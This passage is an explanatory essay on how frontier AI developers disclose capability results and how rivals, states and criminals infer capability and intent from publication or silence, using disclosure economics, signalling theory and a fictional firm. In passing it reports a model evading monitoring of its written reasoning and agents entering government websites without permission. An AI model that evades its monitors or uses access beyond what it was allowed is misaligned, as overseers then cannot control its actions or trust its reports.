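# What AI developers should publish about frontier capabilities when adversaries read the results

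## What developers publish and who reads it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and several others in China. When one of these companies releases a model, it usually publishes some account of what the model can do. Customers, safety researchers and civil servants read that account, and competitors, foreign analysts and professional hackers can read it too.

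A *capability result* is any finding about what a model can do, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), the outcome of a test for dangerous skills, a demonstration, or an unpublished measurement from training. *Intent* is what the developer plans to do with a capability, or how fast it plans to move. Outsiders often learn about both from the same document and can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

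### The channels

Developers publish the most detail in the system card, or model card, which they issue with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is typical. It covers help with biological and chemical weapons, the automation of AI research, hacking, and the model's conduct as an agent, meaning a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. In the card, Anthropic also assessed the model against thresholds in its own safety policy and judged that it could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon but not a novel one.

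A risk report assesses risk across a company's models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues claim by claim that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's wishes, and it includes notes on redaction and on models the company has not released. Benchmark scores reach more readers than such documents because launch posts and leaderboards repeat them. Research papers describe methods as well as scores, and demonstrations show a model using the capability.

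Executives' statements are looser and sometimes more revealing. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has published two essays on slowing the frontier. OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney over agents that had entered Australian government websites without permission, as Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* recounts. In early December 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and five other companies joined the US government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption that should withstand quantum computers. They made the appeal before most people knew what had happened to existing encryption. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported it in *AI #197* and put off a full account until the situation was clearer.

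Readers also draw conclusions from what developers leave out. When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model without making clear whether it had tested the model for safety, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* treated the omission as a reason to doubt how seriously China takes AI safety. That is a lot to conclude about a country from one company's silence.

### The readers

Rival developers want to know which approaches work, how far behind they are, and what the competitor will release next. Foreign governments ask similar questions about whole countries. After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described an argument in Washington over how quickly China was catching up. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely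 erased it. People can evidently draw very different estimates from public results. Homeland Security Newswire suggests that Chinese laboratories' technical papers may also help policymakers elsewhere understand what Chinese models can do.

Criminals want to know which tasks a model will help with and how well its safeguards hold. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models evaluated when run as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production. Anyone defending against misuse needs that finding, but attackers can read it too.

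Regulators need two measurements that are easy to run together. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued that developers should report what a model can do with its safeguards off, and how it behaves with them on. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be dangerous to the public if someone steals it or talks it out of refusing. A model that refuses nothing may be harmless because it does not know enough. Either figure alone can mislead. (Regulators also receive some reports privately.)

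Investors look for signs of who is ahead and whether the spending will pay off. DeepSeek's R1 model was more capable and efficient than investors had expected, and Nvidia, which sells AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, so the readers of its safety documents now include shareholders.

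The public mostly wants to know whether a product is useful and whether it is dangerous, but few people will read a system card to find out, so intermediaries read the cards for them. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns 28 cards from nine laboratories into trading cards that compare models and point out gaps in the reporting. It lists the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. Zvi reviews the major cards at length as they appear. Foreign analysts can use these digests as easily as the public can.

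### Four kinds of information in one result

Suppose a fictional company, Harrow, publishes this sentence: "After training on two million simulated repairs, our model fixed 70 of 100 faults in power-grid software, while our best engineers fixed 55, and next year it will maintain our data centres."

Harrow has disclosed a *possibility*, that a model can do this kind of work at all, and a *level*, that the model fixed 70 faults while the engineers fixed 55. The two million simulated repairs disclose *method*. The plan for the data centres discloses *intent*, in this case for internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. Different readers will focus on different disclosures. A rival that had given up on the problem mainly learns that somebody solved it, whereas one whose model already fixes 65 faults will look first at the training. Someone who wants to attack a power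 grid may infer that the model can also find faults, since it has to find them before it can fix them.

Harrow could publish the score without revealing the method or the intent, but any good score would still show that the capability is possible. Withholding technical details therefore protects only some of what a result conveys.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related set of distinctions in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information, or the possibility of its spread, will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Detailed specifications, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, are a data hazard. A general idea can be hazardous even without the details. For example, demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will build one. Drawing attention to a known but potent idea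 is an attention hazard, because an adversary would otherwise have to search through countless ways of doing harm. A statement can also reveal something about the person who makes it, which Bostrom called a signalling hazard. Harrow's method corresponds roughly to data, possibility to ideas and attention, and intent to signalling, while level has no obvious counterpart. Bostrom was compiling a catalogue and declined to estimate how common or serious these harms are, so his paper helps a developer identify how a disclosure could cause harm but gives little help in judging whether it will.

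### Why developers publish at all

Developers have several reasons to publish even when silence might be safer, and these reasons tend to occur together. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned of machine-made disinformation, urged governments to track the progress of AI capabilities, and said it was hiring. Another reason is accountability, which legislators may make compulsory. The Frontier Act, a bill before the US Congress that Hashim described in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* in July 2026, would require frontier developers to release transparency reports. Publication also lets outsiders check a company's conclusions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi compared Anthropic's latest system card with an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and he rejected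 the company's verdict on that risk. Such checks are limited while a private company is "grading its own homework", as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* put it. The desire to sell models also works against this scrutiny. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi complained that Google had switched between older models in its comparisons so that the new one always won.

### From open publication to withholding

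In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. It published a technical paper, benchmark scores, samples of its writing and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, citing the risk of misuse. The company had said in its charter a year earlier that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and it said GPT-2 might be an early example of this. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, sharing the largest ones with selected partners first, and published the full model that November.

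The decision drew immediate criticism. The digital-rights group EFF objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up, and KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discussed accusations that the company wanted hype. Others followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI recorded in its six-month review that the software company Hugging Face and the university group behind a similar model, GROVER, had also held back their large versions.

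The episode doesn't show how much the delay achieved. By the time of that review, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. OpenAI had given them plenty to work from by disclosing that such a model was possible, how capable it was and much of the method: the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the size of the dataset and how it had picked the web pages. It had expected some replication and said it wanted to limit who would do it first and give the field time to talk. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse, which is equally consistent with the delay having worked and with the model never having been very dangerous.

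Four years later, OpenAI published pages of scores in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 placed around the top 10% of test takers. Citing competition and safety, the company withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. The report does describe how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its prediction error, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It plots the forecast on a scale where GPT-4's own compute equals 1, so readers can see how accurate the forecast was but not how much compute GPT-4 used. Even without that figure, rivals learned something valuable, that a developer can predict some of what a large training run will deliver before paying for it.

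The secrecy was also incomplete. The research firm SemiAnalysis later published, in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, what it presented as the model's design and costs.

### Practice in 2026

The large American developers still say little about their methods, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, but they now write far more about danger. Google issued a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon and a separate 217-page safety report. Zvi summarises the card's account of training as the usual data, typical methods and Google's own chips. Some of what companies report about danger reflects badly on them. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its written reasoning better than its predecessor did in some tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment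 of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

Much of this detail is new. When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2025, Meta had publicly described its weapons-related tests on Llama 3.1 in one vague sentence, and DeepSeek's model card for V3 included no safety evaluation.

Chinese developers still publish much less of this kind. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found a published safety result specific to the model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. The Indian Express reported that only nine of those results were available at or before launch, and that the researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. A general claim to have tested a model did not count.

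The percentage depends on how the models were counted. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the total includes 116 research models, and that the analysts did not extend a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that tests its flagship and then releases nine variants therefore scores one in ten. SemiAnalysis itself noted that developers may have run tests without publishing the results. The counting rule has less effect on a related finding, that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers together.

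A count like SemiAnalysis's would miss some of the testing in China that reaches the public. CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute, has found high safety and security risks in Chinese models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the results CAICT reports are anonymised. SemiAnalysis also gave no matching figure for American companies, so its count cannot show how wide the gap between China and the United States is. Some developers outside China also have weak safety practices. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI and Mistral as well as DeepSeek.

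Developers do not always control what they publish. Z.ai kept a public ledger of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had identified, and said the ledger listed only those already public. It has since taken the ledger down, and now says on its website that future findings will appear through state databases. Homeland Security Newswire infers that Beijing may prevent disclosures that a laboratory wants to make. Z.ai has offered paying subscribers access to its next model, GLM 5.4, but is withholding the weights, the files that would let anyone run the model themselves. Willison quotes the company's promise to release them "responsibly after completing necessary safety hardening".

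## How outsiders infer intent from publication and from silence

Z.ai's promise to release GLM 5.4 after more safety work is consistent with at least two intentions. The company may need the time to make the model safe, or it may want to sell access for a while before anyone can run the model for free. Outsiders can't see which, so they have to ask how likely the company's actions would be under each explanation.

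### Working backwards from a publication

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives, shows how much such reasoning should change a reader's mind. Suppose Harrow, the fictional company with the power-grid model, has just tested a new model's hacking skills. A reader wants to know whether Harrow is racing (building more capable models as fast as it can) or cautious, and starts by giving each a 50% probability. The reader estimates that a racing developer would publish a result like this 60% of the time, to impress customers and recruits, and a cautious one 30% of the time.

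Now picture 200 developers in Harrow's position, 100 of each kind. Sixty racing developers and 30 cautious ones publish, so 60 of the 90 that publish are racing, and a reader who sees Harrow publish should move from 50% to 67%. Of the 110 that stay silent, 40 are racing, so silence should lower the belief to 36%. In symbols:

P(racing | publishes) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.67

P(racing | silent) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.36

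If the two estimates were 6% and 3%, publication would still raise the belief to 67%, but silence would lower it only to 49%, because nearly every developer of either kind would be silent. This is a reason not to judge DeepSeek harshly for saying so little about the testing of v3.2. SemiAnalysis found a safety result for fewer than 4% of Chinese releases, so readers can infer very little about the company from one more release without a result.

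A reader's conclusion also depends on their starting belief. A reader who began at 90% would end at 95% after publication and 84% after silence. A suspicious foreign ministry and a friendly journalist can therefore both reason correctly from the same system card and still disagree widely.

The result in the example depends mostly on the 60% and 30% figures, which are invented. Another reader might swap them, thinking that cautious developers test harder for dangerous skills and feel obliged to warn people. If Harrow publishes, that reader's estimate of the chance that it is racing falls to 33%. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview can be read either way. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 the company published a 244-page system card for a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. It gave selected technology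 partners access so that defenders could get ahead. A reader who expects cautious developers to issue warnings will take the card as a warning, while one who expects racing developers to advertise will notice that it showed rivals how good Anthropic's best model was.

Readers can also count the same evidence several times. If Harrow puts its result in a system card, a launch post and an interview with its chief executive, a careless reader might apply the two-to-one ratio three times and arrive at 89%. But Harrow made one decision to publicise one result, so the reader's estimate should stay near 67%.

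### The missing fission papers

In Harrow's case silence lowers suspicion. It can also raise it, if the reader had good reason to expect publications.

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov discovered, with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium atoms sometimes split without a neutron to set them off. Two years later, as a lieutenant in the Red Army, he got hold of some recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from them. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear weapon, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. A bookseller's blog, JF Ptak Science Books, says the lack of any American response to a Soviet discovery also helped to convince the Soviets, though this is weak evidence.

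Scientists in the West really were holding papers back. In November 1940 Patrick Blackett, a scientific adviser to the British government, wrote a covering letter for four short papers on uranium fission that he said "couldn't be published" because of secrecy. The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007) quotes the letter, in which Blackett also admits he had forgotten about the papers for some months.

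Flyorov's inference fits the same formula. Suppose he thought there was a 20% chance of a secret Western programme before he opened the journals. If there was one, the papers would vanish perhaps 90% of the time. If there wasn't, they might still vanish 10% of the time, because the war had moved physicists to other work. Finding no papers then raises his estimate to 69%. Their absence is strong evidence because physicists had been publishing eagerly on fission since 1939, and researchers in such an active field don't usually stop publishing without a reason. A developer that publishes its hacking scores for three years and then stops gives readers the same sort of evidence, while one that never published them reveals much less.

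Flyorov couldn't learn from the gap how far the Americans had got or how their bomb would work. He supplied the physics himself in a letter to his former chief, Igor Kurchatov, with pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flyorov wrote to Stalin, although it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

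Flyorov drew the right conclusion from the missing articles, but they don't fully explain why the Soviet bomb programme began, because his government already had better evidence. Högselius and Klüppelberg point out in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence had reported the British and American efforts soon after the German invasion of June 1941. The government was slow to act even on those reports. Stalin began a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, under pressure from both his scientists and his spies. Kurchatov, who directed it, later complained to the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, that the state of the work was "completely unsatisfactory".

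### Rules fixed in advance

Flyorov could learn from the gap because somebody had chosen to create it. Suppose instead that a law, passed before Harrow tested anything, requires every developer to publish its hacking results, whatever they are. Racing and cautious developers now both publish 100% of the time, so seeing a publication leaves the reader's belief at 50%.

| What the reader sees | Share of racing developers that would do it | Share of cautious developers that would do it | Belief that Harrow is racing |
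|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow chooses to publish | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| Harrow chooses silence | 40% | 70% | 36% |
| Harrow publishes because a law requires it | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Harrow adopts the same rule of its own accord | 20% | 50% | 29% |

Readers still learn from the report's content, since a score of 80 out of 100 is as useful to an attacker with the rule as without it. If the report shows that Harrow trained the model specifically to break into networks, they also learn about intent. A company that adopts the rule voluntarily reveals something by doing so, as the last row shows with two more invented figures. If a legislature imposes the rule on everybody, it removes that signal along with the others.

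Outside pressure makes a delay weaker evidence of a developer's intent. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners in June 2026 and postponed the wider release because the US government had asked it to. A developer racing its competitors might well have complied too, so the delay is poor evidence that OpenAI is cautious.

A rule works like this only if it leaves the developer few choices. If Harrow can decide which tests to run, or when a model counts as finished, readers must again guess why it chose as it did. A rule that requires publication but not testing may also discourage developers from testing, because they would have to publish whatever they found.

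A safety policy can give outsiders information that the company may not have meant to reveal, which they can use to better predict its next move. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that might cause a catastrophe. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) quotes the new wording, under which Anthropic would delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic says it is holding back a dangerous model under this policy, a rival can infer that Anthropic thinks it is well ahead. If Anthropic later resumes without announcing any new safeguard, the rival has reason to think that the lead has gone.

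### Unravelling

Developers without a rule may still find that silence conceals less than they hoped. Suppose many developers each know their own model's score on a coding test, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay more for a better model. Each developer can publish its score at no cost or say nothing, but it cannot lie. If all of them stay silent, customers assume an average score of 50, so every developer above 50 does better by publishing. The remaining silent developers then average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and the silent average falls to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

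Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached the same conclusion for a seller with no competitors. His seller has a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller labels it "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If he leaves it unlabelled, they should conclude that it is empty. The seller expects this, so he writes the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, likewise found that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product.

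The conditions are demanding because the seller must know the truth, buyers must be able to check it easily, and it must be clear which direction is bad. Grossman contrasts a doctor who names his medical school with one who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because nobody knows what "best" means. A developer that calls a model its safest yet is making a claim closer to the second doctor's. Grossman showed that when quality is too hard to verify, a warranty against some visible failure can signal quality instead, since buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than full cover. A developer could similarly accept liability for harm its model causes, though a warranty against catastrophe would be much harder to write than one on a car.

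People disagree about whether a high or a low score on a dangerous capability is bad, so they interpret a developer's silence differently. A customer who uses a model to look for security flaws fears a low score and will take silence to mean the model is weak, while a regulator fears a high score and will take it to mean the model is dangerous.

### Why some silence survives

Unravelling is incomplete if publishing harms the developer. Robert Verrecchia showed this in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) for a manager whose disclosures might help competitors. In the coding example, suppose publishing loses the developer 10 points' worth of value, whatever its score. At the score *t* where a developer is indifferent, publishing is worth *t* − 10 and silence is worth the average of the silent scores, *t*/2. These are equal when *t* = 20. Developers below 20 stay silent, and customers value each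 of them at 10, their average score. If the loss is 25 points, developers below 50 stay silent. If it is 50 points or more, nobody publishes.

Readers may also doubt whether there is anything to publish. Ronald Dye analysed this in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Let publication be free again, but suppose that half the developers never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't. Their models still average 50. A silent developer may be one of these, or it may have a poor score to hide. The threshold is the score that equals the average of this mixed group:

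*t* = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × *t*/100 × *t*/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × *t*/100)

which gives a *t* of about 41. Developers that know their score is below 41 can now hide among those that have no score. It does not take much doubt to shelter them. If only one developer in ten had skipped the test, the threshold would still be 24.

Dye's condition is common in AI, where outsiders often don't know what a company has tested. A developer with an alarming result and one that never ran the test may publish identical model cards, so evidence of which tests took place is valuable even if the scores stay private.

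Rivals also use silence to judge whether something is possible. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, model two firms working on a problem that may have no solution. In their equilibrium, a firm that solves it early publishes to secure the credit before the other can share it. A firm that solves it later keeps quiet and hopes its rival will give up. Early silence is therefore more discouraging than late silence. Suppose a firm initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the problem is solvable and that, if it is, each firm has had a 30% chance of solving it by now. If the firm has failed and its rival would have announced a solution, the rival's silence means that both have failed, and the belief falls to 33%. If the rival would have hidden a solution, the firm has only its own failure to go on, and the belief falls to 41%. (In the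 model it would fall slightly further, because a rival that had succeeded might have finished the product by then.) Song and Zhao assume that publication gives the other firm the whole solution, which is far more than a benchmark score reveals.

### When investors and adversaries read the same score

Verrecchia's cost of publishing is the same for every score. For an AI developer, it probably rises with the score, since investors reward a high score in hacking while criminals and rival states react to it. On the same scale from 0 to 100, for example, publishing might cost nothing up to 80 and 60 above that, where the model becomes useful to serious attackers, governments step in and thieves take an interest. If a developer can either publish its exact score or say nothing, the stable outcome is that developers between 43 and 80 publish and the rest stay silent. The silent scores average 43,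 but nearly a third of the silent developers score above 80. An investor who assumes the worst of silent developers will therefore undervalue some excellent companies, and an intelligence service that dismisses them as weak will miss the models it most wants to know about.

Everything so far assumes that readers can check a score. Many statements about capability are *cheap talk*, meaning they are easy to make and nobody can check them, such as an executive's remark that an unreleased model is astonishing. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons asked when such talk can be informative if two listeners with different interests hear it.

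Suppose a hypothetical developer, Harrow, has a model that is either strong or weak. Harrow gains 10 if investors believe the model is strong. If rivals believe it is strong, they speed up, and Harrow loses 12 if the model is actually weak but only 6 if it is strong, because its lead protects it. In private, Harrow would tell investors the model is strong and rivals that it is weak, whatever the truth, so both should ignore what it says. A public claim of strength reaches both audiences. If they believe it, Harrow gains 4 overall when the model is strong and loses 2 when it is weak. Harrow would therefore make the claim only if the model were strong, so both audiences can believe it.

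Adversaries who listen can make a developer's boast more credible, but they can also prevent communication that would otherwise have worked. Suppose investors would punish a false claim so heavily that a weak Harrow would not lie to them in private, so they can trust what it tells them there. If the rivals' reaction to a public claim would cost even a strong Harrow 12, it will not claim strength in public, and investors who have to rely on public statements will learn nothing. The outcome depends on whether a strong developer can bear its adversaries' reaction more easily than a weak one can. That seems likely when rivals are reacting to a commercial lead, but it is less obvious when the threat is theft, since the best model is also the one most worth stealing.

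### Talk, costs and indices

Claims about intent are harder to believe than claims about scores, because outsiders have no test to rerun. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes the general problem that people cannot credibly reveal private information when others know they have reason to misrepresent it. This problem applies to a developer that calls itself careful, since it has plenty of reason to do so.

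Harrow, an AI developer, may be able to prove that it is cautious with a *costly signal*, an act that readers believe because a developer without that intent would lose too much by it. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth 5 to Harrow, through lighter regulation and easier hiring. A three-month delay would set Harrow back 2 if it is cautious, but 10 if it is racing to be first. Delaying would therefore leave it 3 ahead if it is cautious and 5 behind if it is racing, so readers can infer caution from a delay. If the delay set both kinds of developer back 2, both would delay and readers would learn nothing. The signal depends on the difference between their losses. A safety institute that would bankrupt a start-up proves nothing about a very rich company's intent, because the company could afford it whether or not it was cautious.

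Outsiders also have to allow for accidental delays. If 50% of cautious developers and 5% of racing ones would delay a release to protect their reputations, a delay lowers outsiders' belief that Harrow is racing from 50% to 9%. But if training problems also delay a fifth of the remaining releases, and outsiders can't tell which kind of delay they are seeing, the belief falls only to 29%.

The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a broader distinction between *signals* and *indices* in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Signals are statements and acts whose meaning rests on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note, and honest and dishonest actors can send them equally easily. Indices are behaviour that observers believe to be tied to an actor's real capabilities or intentions. An AI company's pledge to go slowly is a signal, while its chip orders and job advertisements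 are closer to indices. Jervis warned that actors can manipulate indices too once they know who is watching. A company caught bluffing will find it harder to convince observers of its next claim.

A developer that delays a model to prove it is cautious loses sales even if its caution is sincere. Reassurance differs from a threat in this respect, because someone who makes a threat loses nothing if the other side gives way.

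### *Decoding Intentions* and the dispute over it

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies these ideas to AI. It sorts costly signals into four groups. *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models. *Sunk costs*, such as money spent on testing facilities, come at the start. *Instalment costs*, such as submitting to continuing verification, come later. *Reducible costs*, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret, come at the start, but the sender can earn them back over time.

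The report then compared two release decisions. OpenAI had published a system card with GPT-4 that described the model's risks. Researchers liked the card, but it seemed to work poorly as a signal of commitment to safety because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous research preview, but competitors took it as the start of a race, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its reviews faster. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company put out something comparable. CSET treated the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost, which made the company's claims about safety more credible.

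Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time. Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in the New York Times that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded her and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis of how the public can understand the intentions of countries and companies that develop AI. Altman had a point by the paper's own reasoning. Readers take a director's criticism of her own company seriously because it is awkward to make.

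The quarrel became part of a larger dispute. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, which relays a New Yorker account, Altman allegedly misrepresented some directors as supporting Toner's removal, and the board discovered this when its members compared notes. Altman called his conduct "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. The board dismissed him in November 2023, he was back within five days, and Toner left. In an interview that Fortune (2024) covered, she accused him of repeated dishonesty. She has also said that the press overstated the paper's role in the affair.

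The dispute rather obscured a weakness in the paper's central comparison. An act can only persuade people who know about it, and when Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, most outsiders did not know there was anything to hold back. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that Dario Amodei has since said he feared setting off an arms race and called the decision "very commercially expensive". It probably was expensive, but that is Amodei's own estimate, and outsiders cannot easily check how much revenue Anthropic gave up. The delay is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted in 2022 than of what it wants now, especially because it has loosened its promise to delay. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* does warn that companies may think about costs differently from governments and that some signals are unintentional, as the effect of ChatGPT on Google illustrates.

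A more visible case came in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its training. Toner called the pause a positive sign and said that pacing the frontier, or deliberately limiting the speed of development, means giving laboratories enough time to meet reasonable safety standards "either by choice or because they have to". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view and adds that nothing guarantees the companies will take enough time. Her distinction between choice and necessity matters for inferring OpenAI's intent, because a pause is evidence that a company wants to be careful only if the company had an alternative.

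### When defence looks like attack

Governments face a harder version of the same problem. Jervis gave the best-known account of the *security dilemma* in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so two states that want only security can end up arming against each other. He thought the danger depended on whether attack is easier than defence and whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. It is greatest when attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike.

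*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that general-purpose models are easy to convert from civilian to military use, which makes it difficult to tell why another state is building them. The purpose of Harrow's power-grid model was similarly unclear. When Anthropic published its account of Mythos Preview and gave the model to American technology companies for defence, a Chinese official could have believed everything it said about protecting software and still concluded that Chinese networks were now easier to break into.

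## What an adversary learns that it did not already know

That Chinese official could already have read about Mythos Preview in the press before Anthropic announced it in April 2026. In late March, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a data store that anyone could search. The draft called Claude Mythos the company's most powerful model so far and warned about its hacking abilities. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model and blamed human error for the leak. The system card that followed still gave foreign readers plenty of detail, but the model's existence and rough strength were already public.

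The harm from publishing a result depends on what it adds to what an adversary already knows or would soon have found out. An adversary can also learn a result by reasoning from public evidence, using the developer's products, hiring its staff or stealing its files. Suppose a developer has found a training trick that would save a rival six months. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the rival has already worked out the trick, a 10% chance that it has inferred it from the developer's product, a 20% chance that a former employee has explained it, and a 10% chance that somebody has stolen it. If these chances are independent, there is a 52% chance (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9) that the rival still doesn't know the trick. Publication would then save the rival about three months on average. If it would have found the trick within two months anyway, the average saving falls to about one month.

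The chances are probably not independent, because a rival clever enough to guess the trick is also likely to hire the right people. Some rivals will therefore know nearly everything and others nearly nothing. Publication can also help a reader who already has the information, by confirming it. A rival with a stolen file, for example, has to consider that it may be out of date or planted.

### From a hint to a working copy

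A *usable signal* is information that an outsider can use to make faster progress, mount an attack, or better predict what the developer will do next. The table ranks disclosures from least to most useful to a typical rival, with Harrow's power-grid model as the example.

| Kind of information | What Harrow might disclose | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A model can repair power-grid software | Stop doubting that the problem has a solution |
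| Direction | Practice on simulated repairs made the difference | Drop other approaches |
| Pace | The score rose from 40 to 70 in six months | Estimate when Harrow will reach 90 |
| Resource allocation | Half of Harrow's computing power now runs simulations | Infer what Harrow expects to pay off |
| Method | How Harrow built the simulations and scored the repairs | Repeat the training |
| Working artefacts | The simulator and the training code | Skip most of the engineering |
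| Model access | Unlimited use of the model, or its weights | Train a copy on its answers, or simply use it |

Other readers would rank these differently. A criminal who wants to attack a power grid has little use for Harrow's training method but would pay well for access to the model.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed an unusual amount about the company's pace. It gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. This measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one), so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. The remaining drop is roughly as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

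Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's internal pretraining metrics give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, laboratories typically guard such numbers as trade secrets, and no comparable figures from other companies are available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for publishing its metrics "at a real cost to itself".

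Publishing these results may help rivals less than it seems to. OpenAI measured its models on internal code that rivals don't have, so rivals cannot place their own models on the same chart. They can see that OpenAI's progress sped up sharply in 2026, and they can read its explanation that most of the acceleration came from long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a smaller part from automation. A rival that had been moving money away from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, might find that explanation more useful than the numbers.

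Even a list of authors can show how a company allocates its people, which is useful to a recruiter. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists who proposed DeepSeek's training algorithm, who kept the training stable and who led the work on code and mathematics. It also marks the names of people who had left with an asterisk.

### o1 and the open models that followed

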